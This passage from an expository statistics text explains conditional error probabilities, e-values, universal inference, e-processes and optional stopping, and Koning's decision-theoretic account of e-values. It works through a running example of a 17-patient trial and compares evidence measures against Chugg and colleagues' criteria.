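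An error statistician could object that the medical report of 0.2 omits how rare such results are under H0, when only about 1% of trials end with 8 or 9 successes and only 0.26% end with 9 or more. But error statisticians who condition on the measuring instrument already ignore how often the researcher would have used that instrument. They can ignore the probability of getting "8 or 9" for the same reason, because it is the same under H0 and H1. The only evidence about which hypothesis is true is therefore which of the two counts occurred.

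In less symmetrical problems, the grouping can depend on the hypothesis, which weakens the argument for conditioning on it. Other groupings can also give absurd reports. Berger tests several using a measurement for which the likelihood ratio in favour of H0 can never exceed 2. If he groups results by the smaller p-value instead of the larger, the reported error approaches 1/3 as the evidence against H0 becomes overwhelming. A grouping that Kiefer proposed in 1977 gives an error close to zero for accepting H0 at a ratio of only 2. Berger prefers the larger p-value mainly because its error rates always agree with the Bayesian ones. This is a good reason for someone who already trusts the Bayesian answer, but a frequentist may want a reason that doesn't depend on it.

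Berger, Boukai and Wang extended the method in 1997 to tests of a precise H0 against a composite alternative. The researcher assigns weights to the parameter values in the alternative, and the reported Type I error probability equals the probability of H0 under those weights. For ten normal measurements whose mean is 2.3 standard errors from its H0 value, Berger gets an error probability of 0.28 with conventional weights, while the p-value is 0.021. At 2.9 standard errors, the error probability is 0.11 and the p-value is 0.0037. The conditional Type II error probability still depends on the unknown parameter, so only its average matches the Bayesian probability.

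### E-values

An e-value is a score E that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that H0 allows. It doesn't require grouping the results. The likelihood ratio of two simple hypotheses qualifies, because its expected value under H0 is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability under H0 that E reaches 1/α is at most α. The same inequality explains why a likelihood ratio reaches k with probability at most 1/k. A researcher who rejects H0 whenever E is at least 20 therefore has a Type I error rate of at most 5%.

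For the 17 patients, the likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 is an e-value of 4, so it permits rejection only at the 25% level. The conditional error for the same result was 20%. For a likelihood ratio of R, the rejection level is 1/R and the conditional error is 1/(1 + R), so the two are almost equal when R is large.

The e-value of 4 is low because the data fit a success rate of 0.8 poorly. A researcher who does not know what success rate to expect can average over the possibilities. Giving equal weight to every θ from 0 to 1 produces a likelihood ratio of 26.6, which was rounded to 27 in the discussion of Lindley's paradox. The average is a single distribution chosen in advance, so this ratio is also an e-value, and it is high enough to reject H0 at the 5% level.

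| Alternative to θ = 0.2 | Score for 9 successes | Expected score under H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Average over 0 to 1 | 26.6 | 1 |
| Fitted to the data | 91 | 5.86 |
| Fitted, then divided by 5.86 | 15.6 | 1 |

The fitted ratio of 91 is not an e-value, because its expected value is too high. Dividing it by 5.86 gives an e-value of 15.6, which no longer reaches 20.

If the researcher could have guessed the right alternative, averaging gives a smaller likelihood ratio than fixing that alternative would have. With 14 successes, the ratio is about 4.2 million for a fixed alternative of 0.8 and about 970,000 for the average. That reduction is small compared with the protection averaging gives against a bad guess.

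### When H0 leaves a parameter open

Suppose the researchers do not know how well the old treatment works. They treat patients in pairs, one with each treatment, and H0 is only that the two success rates are equal. Under H1, the rate is 0.8 for the new treatment and 0.2 for the old. An e-value must now have an expected value of at most 1 under H0, whatever the shared success rate is.

Universal inference, a general method published in 2020, divides the probability of the data under H1 by their highest probability under any member of H0. If H0 is true, this denominator is at least as large as the probability under the true member, so the score cannot exceed the likelihood ratio against that member, and that ratio has an expected value of at most 1. The researcher can average over a composite H1 in the numerator, as before.

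| Result for one pair | Probability under H1 | Highest probability under H0 | Universal inference | Log-optimal e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new treatment works | 0.64 | 0.25 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Both work | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Neither works | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Only the old treatment works | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last column compares H1 with a common rate of one half, which gives every result probability 0.25. If the true common rate is θ, the expected value of this score is

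0.64 + 1.44 × θ(1 − θ),

which is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1. It is therefore a valid e-value for any common rate. The expected value of the universal score never exceeds 0.76, so that method gives away part of what the researcher could have claimed. (The waste is much smaller if she fits one common rate to a whole batch of pairs instead of a new rate to each pair.)

An e-value is log-optimal if its expected logarithm under H1 is as high as possible. Researchers multiply e-values from successive pairs or studies, and the average logarithm determines how fast the product grows. For simple hypotheses, the log-optimal e-value is the likelihood ratio. For a composite H0, it is, under suitable conditions, a Bayes factor with particular weights on H0. In this example, all the weight is on a common rate of 0.5. Most other weights would not produce an e-value. For example, comparing H1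 with a common rate of 0.2 gives a score whose expected value is 2.125 if the common rate is really 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 1 for an e-value.

Chugg and colleagues note that when H1 is simple, the log-optimal e-value is at least as high as the universal one for every possible result. But it can violate coherence, the requirement that the evidence against a broad hypothesis not exceed the evidence against a narrower one inside it. Suppose both patients in a pair recover. The log-optimal e-value is 0.64 against "the rates are equal" but only 0.16/0.81 = 0.20 against "both rates are 0.9". Universal inference gives 0.16 and 0.20, which satisfies coherence here.

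### Adding studies and stopping early

Researchers can multiply e-values from independent studies even if they ran the second study because of what they saw in the first. Whatever the first e-value was, the second has an expected value of at most 1 under H0, so the expected product is also at most 1. The standard ways of combining two p-values, by contrast, assume that the researchers would have run both studies whatever the result of the first.

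Suppose 8 of 17 patients recover in each of two trials. With equal weights on all success rates, each trial has an e-value of 6.65 against θ = 0.2, and the product is 44. Neither trial alone would justify rejection at the 5% level, but together they justify it at the 2.3% level.

If the researchers analyse all 34 patients as one trial, with the same equal weights, they get 110 instead of 44. Both numbers are valid e-values. The product, 44, is lower because the second team started again with equal weights on all success rates and didn't use the first trial's data. If they update the weights with that data, the product is also 110.

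E-values from overlapping data can be averaged but not multiplied. The average is an e-value however closely the individual e-values are related. If two analysts use the same 17 patients, and one gets 4 by choosing a rate of 0.8 while the other gets 26.6 by averaging over all rates, together they can report (4 + 26.6)/2 = 15.3, but they cannot report only the higher e-value.

An e-process is a running score that is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, provided she bases that decision only on the data so far. If H0 is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The running likelihood ratio is an e-process, and so is its average over all success rates.

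The average can also be built up one patient at a time. Before each patient, the researcher estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes among the n patients so far. Her first estimate is 1/2. If the first patient recovers, her score becomes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and her next estimate is 2/3. After 9 successes in 17 patients, her score is 26.6, regardless of the order of the results. She fits the alternative to the data, but uses only earlier patients to predict each new one. With the ordinary fitted ratio, she would also revise her predictions after seeing the results.

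A valid e-value at each sample size isn't enough to make an e-process. Suppose a researcher assigns a score of 20 when an ordinary 5% test rejects H0 and 0 otherwise. At any fixed sample size, the expected score under H0 is at most 1. But if she tests after every observation and stops at the first 20, she is certain to reject a true H0 eventually, just like Armitage's experimenter.

### Choosing the significance level afterwards

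Many researchers plan to test at the 5% level, see a p-value of 0.008, and report that they rejected H0 at the 1% level. Suppose we count a false rejection at level α as a loss of 1/α, so that a false claim at the 1% level costs 100 and one at the 5% level costs 20. A test with a fixed level then has an expected loss of at most α × 1/α = 1 under H0. A researcher who picks 1% or 5% after seeing an exact p-value has an expected loss of

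0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8.

If she always reports the p-value itself as her level, the expected loss is infinite.

Peter Grünwald showed in 2024 that e-values avoid this problem. If a researcher rejects at whatever level her e-value permits, her loss is at most the e-value, so her expected loss is at most 1. With 9 successes in 17 patients and an e-value of 26.6, she can choose a level of 3.8% after seeing the data. Chugg and colleagues add that the only p-values with this property are reciprocals of e-values.

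The guarantee applies to average loss over all the levels she might have reported. It doesn't mean that 3.8% of the rejections she reports at that level are false, or that a true H0 leads to such a report 3.8% of the time.

### A Neyman–Pearson lemma for e-values

Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, uses this loss to define an e-value as a test with many possible verdicts instead of two. An e-value of 20 means rejecting at the 5% level, and one of 100 means rejecting at the 1% level. An ordinary 5% test is then an e-value that can only be 0 or 20.

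The original lemma finds the test with the most power at a given level. With many levels, power is no longer a single number, so the statistician has to say how much she values each strength of evidence. Koning represents this with a utility function U and looks for the e-value with the highest expected utility under H1.

As in the original lemma, the limit on error acts as a budget. Raising the score for a result x uses up the budget in proportion to p0(x) and adds utility in proportion to p1(x). Dividing by p0(x), the best score z for each result is the one that maximises

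R(x) × U(z) − λz,

where R(x) is the likelihood ratio and λ is a price that keeps the expected score under H0 at 1. The solution depends on U:

- If evidence beyond 1/α is worth nothing extra, then U(z) = z up to 1/α and stays constant afterwards. The best score is 1/α when R is above λ and 0 when it is below. This is the Neyman–Pearson test, with λ as its cut-off.
- If U(z) = ln z, the expression is highest at z = R/λ. The expected value of R under H0 is 1, so λ is 1 and the best score is the likelihood ratio itself.

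For the 17 patients, with α = 0.05 in the capped case, the two utilities give these e-values:

| Successes | Utility capped at 20 | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1/16,384 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1/1,024 |
| 7 | 20 | 1/64 |
| 9 | 20 | 4 |
| 11 | 20 | 1,024 |

When exactly 6 patients recovered, the original test used a random draw to reject H0 with probability 0.18. Koning would skip the draw and report 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 as weak evidence. On this view, randomised tests were e-values that statisticians interpreted unhelpfully.

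Koning also covers utilities between these two, and one that assigns separate values to rejections at 10%, 5% and 1%. The theory extends to a composite H0. The best e-value then still depends on a likelihood ratio against H1, but its denominator comes from an enlarged version of H0 and can be hard to compute.

Koning doubts that the capped utility matches what most researchers want, since it makes a rejection at 1% worth no more than one at 5%. But Koning also criticises the e-value literature for treating the logarithm as the right choice everywhere. The logarithm suits long-running data collection, while a researcher who has one batch of data and needs a decision at the 5% level should use the ordinary test.

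In the row for 7 successes, the same data give an e-value of 20 against H0 under one utility and 1/64 under the other, and both are valid. This is a problem for anyone who wants e-values to measure evidence. Koning's theory explains the difference, but it makes the strength of the evidence depend on the statistician's utility. A likelihoodist would say that only the second e-value measures the evidence in the data.

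### The comparison on 21 criteria

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 criteria for a measure of evidence from the Bayesian, likelihoodist and error-statistical literature, and added some of their own. They then judged p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against each. The table gives a selection. Here "likelihood ratio" means the ratio of the likelihoods of two simple hypotheses, and "Bayes factor" means one whose priors come from the analyst's beliefs.

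| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | E-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits long-run error rates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can test one hypothesis without an alternative | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Combines results that may depend on each other | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Allows a further study prompted by the first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
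| Allows optional stopping within a study | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, for some |

By a count of their verdicts, p-values fully meet 8 of the 21 criteria, Bayes factors of this kind meet 14, and simple likelihood ratios meet 16. All e-values meet 12, and at least one e-value meets each of 19. Chugg and colleagues warn against using the list as a scorecard, because the criteria are not equally important. The figure of 19 is especially misleading as a score, because no single e-value meets all 19 criteria. Ramdas and Grünwald also helped to develop e-values, and some of the criteria, such as allowing a further study prompted by the first, were among the reasons for developing them.

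Researchers usually have composite hypotheses, for which the likelihood ratio is of little use. Of the measures compared that can handle such hypotheses, only e-values always keep an error guarantee when one study leads to another.

### What e-values cost

The most practical drawback is a loss of power. When two hypothesized normal means are half a standard deviation apart, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power with 25 observations. A researcher who instead requires a likelihood ratio of at least 20 has only 52% power with the same sample size. Her actual Type I error rate is 0.7%, so she has more protection against false positives than she may need. To get back to 80% power with a single look at the data, she needs 48 observations.

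If she can check after every observation, most of this disadvantage disappears. When H1 is true, she needs about 26 observations on average to reach 20, and she is certain to reach it eventually if she can continue as long as necessary. This doesn't help a researcher who has a fixed budget and can analyze the data only once.

The loss is similar in the trial of 17 patients. The e-value based on the average over all success rates reaches 20 only with 9 or more successes, whereas the usual test rejects H0 with 7 or more. If the true success rate is 0.5, the e-value test rejects H0 half the time and the usual test 83% of the time.

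Converting p-values into e-values does not avoid this. The reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value, because its expected value under H0 is infinite. One valid conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns the patients' p-value of 0.0026 into an e-value of about 10. With this conversion, an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

E-values are also easy to misread. Koning objects to a rule of thumb that treats an e-value of 3.16 as comparable to rejection at the 5% level, because the error guarantee for that e-value is at the 32% level. The looser reading would make e-values look more powerful, but only by giving up the guarantee that distinguishes them.

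Low e-values need even more caution. An e-value that always equals 1 is valid but useless, and a badly chosen one can stay low when H0 is plainly false. Even a likelihood ratio can be hard to interpret if its alternative is only a tool for testing H0. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits came from fair coin flips by compressing it with zip. If zip shortens the string by 10 bits, the e-value is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Nobody would conclude that the string came from the strange distribution implicit in zip. A string that zip fails to shorten may still have a pattern that another program would find.

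A low e-value counts as evidence for H0 only if its reciprocal is an e-value against H1, as it is when the e-value is a likelihood ratio of two simple hypotheses. H1 must also be a serious claim about the world.

E-values conflict only partly with the likelihood principle. The medical team that treated 17 patients and the team that stopped at the eighth failure both get 26.6 by averaging over all success rates, because the constants that depend on the plan cancel. But only the first team can get the corrected fitted ratio of 15.6, because the correction divides by the sum of the fitted probabilities over all possible results, and that sum is infinite for the second team. Chugg and colleagues show that every e-value is at most some likelihood ratio with a member of H0 in the denominator. They call this the loose form of the principle, but it is much weaker than the original, because the numerator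 can be a distribution that nobody would propose as a hypothesis.

An e-value also gives only an upper limit on the error rate, so a reader who wants the actual rate still needs to know the design.
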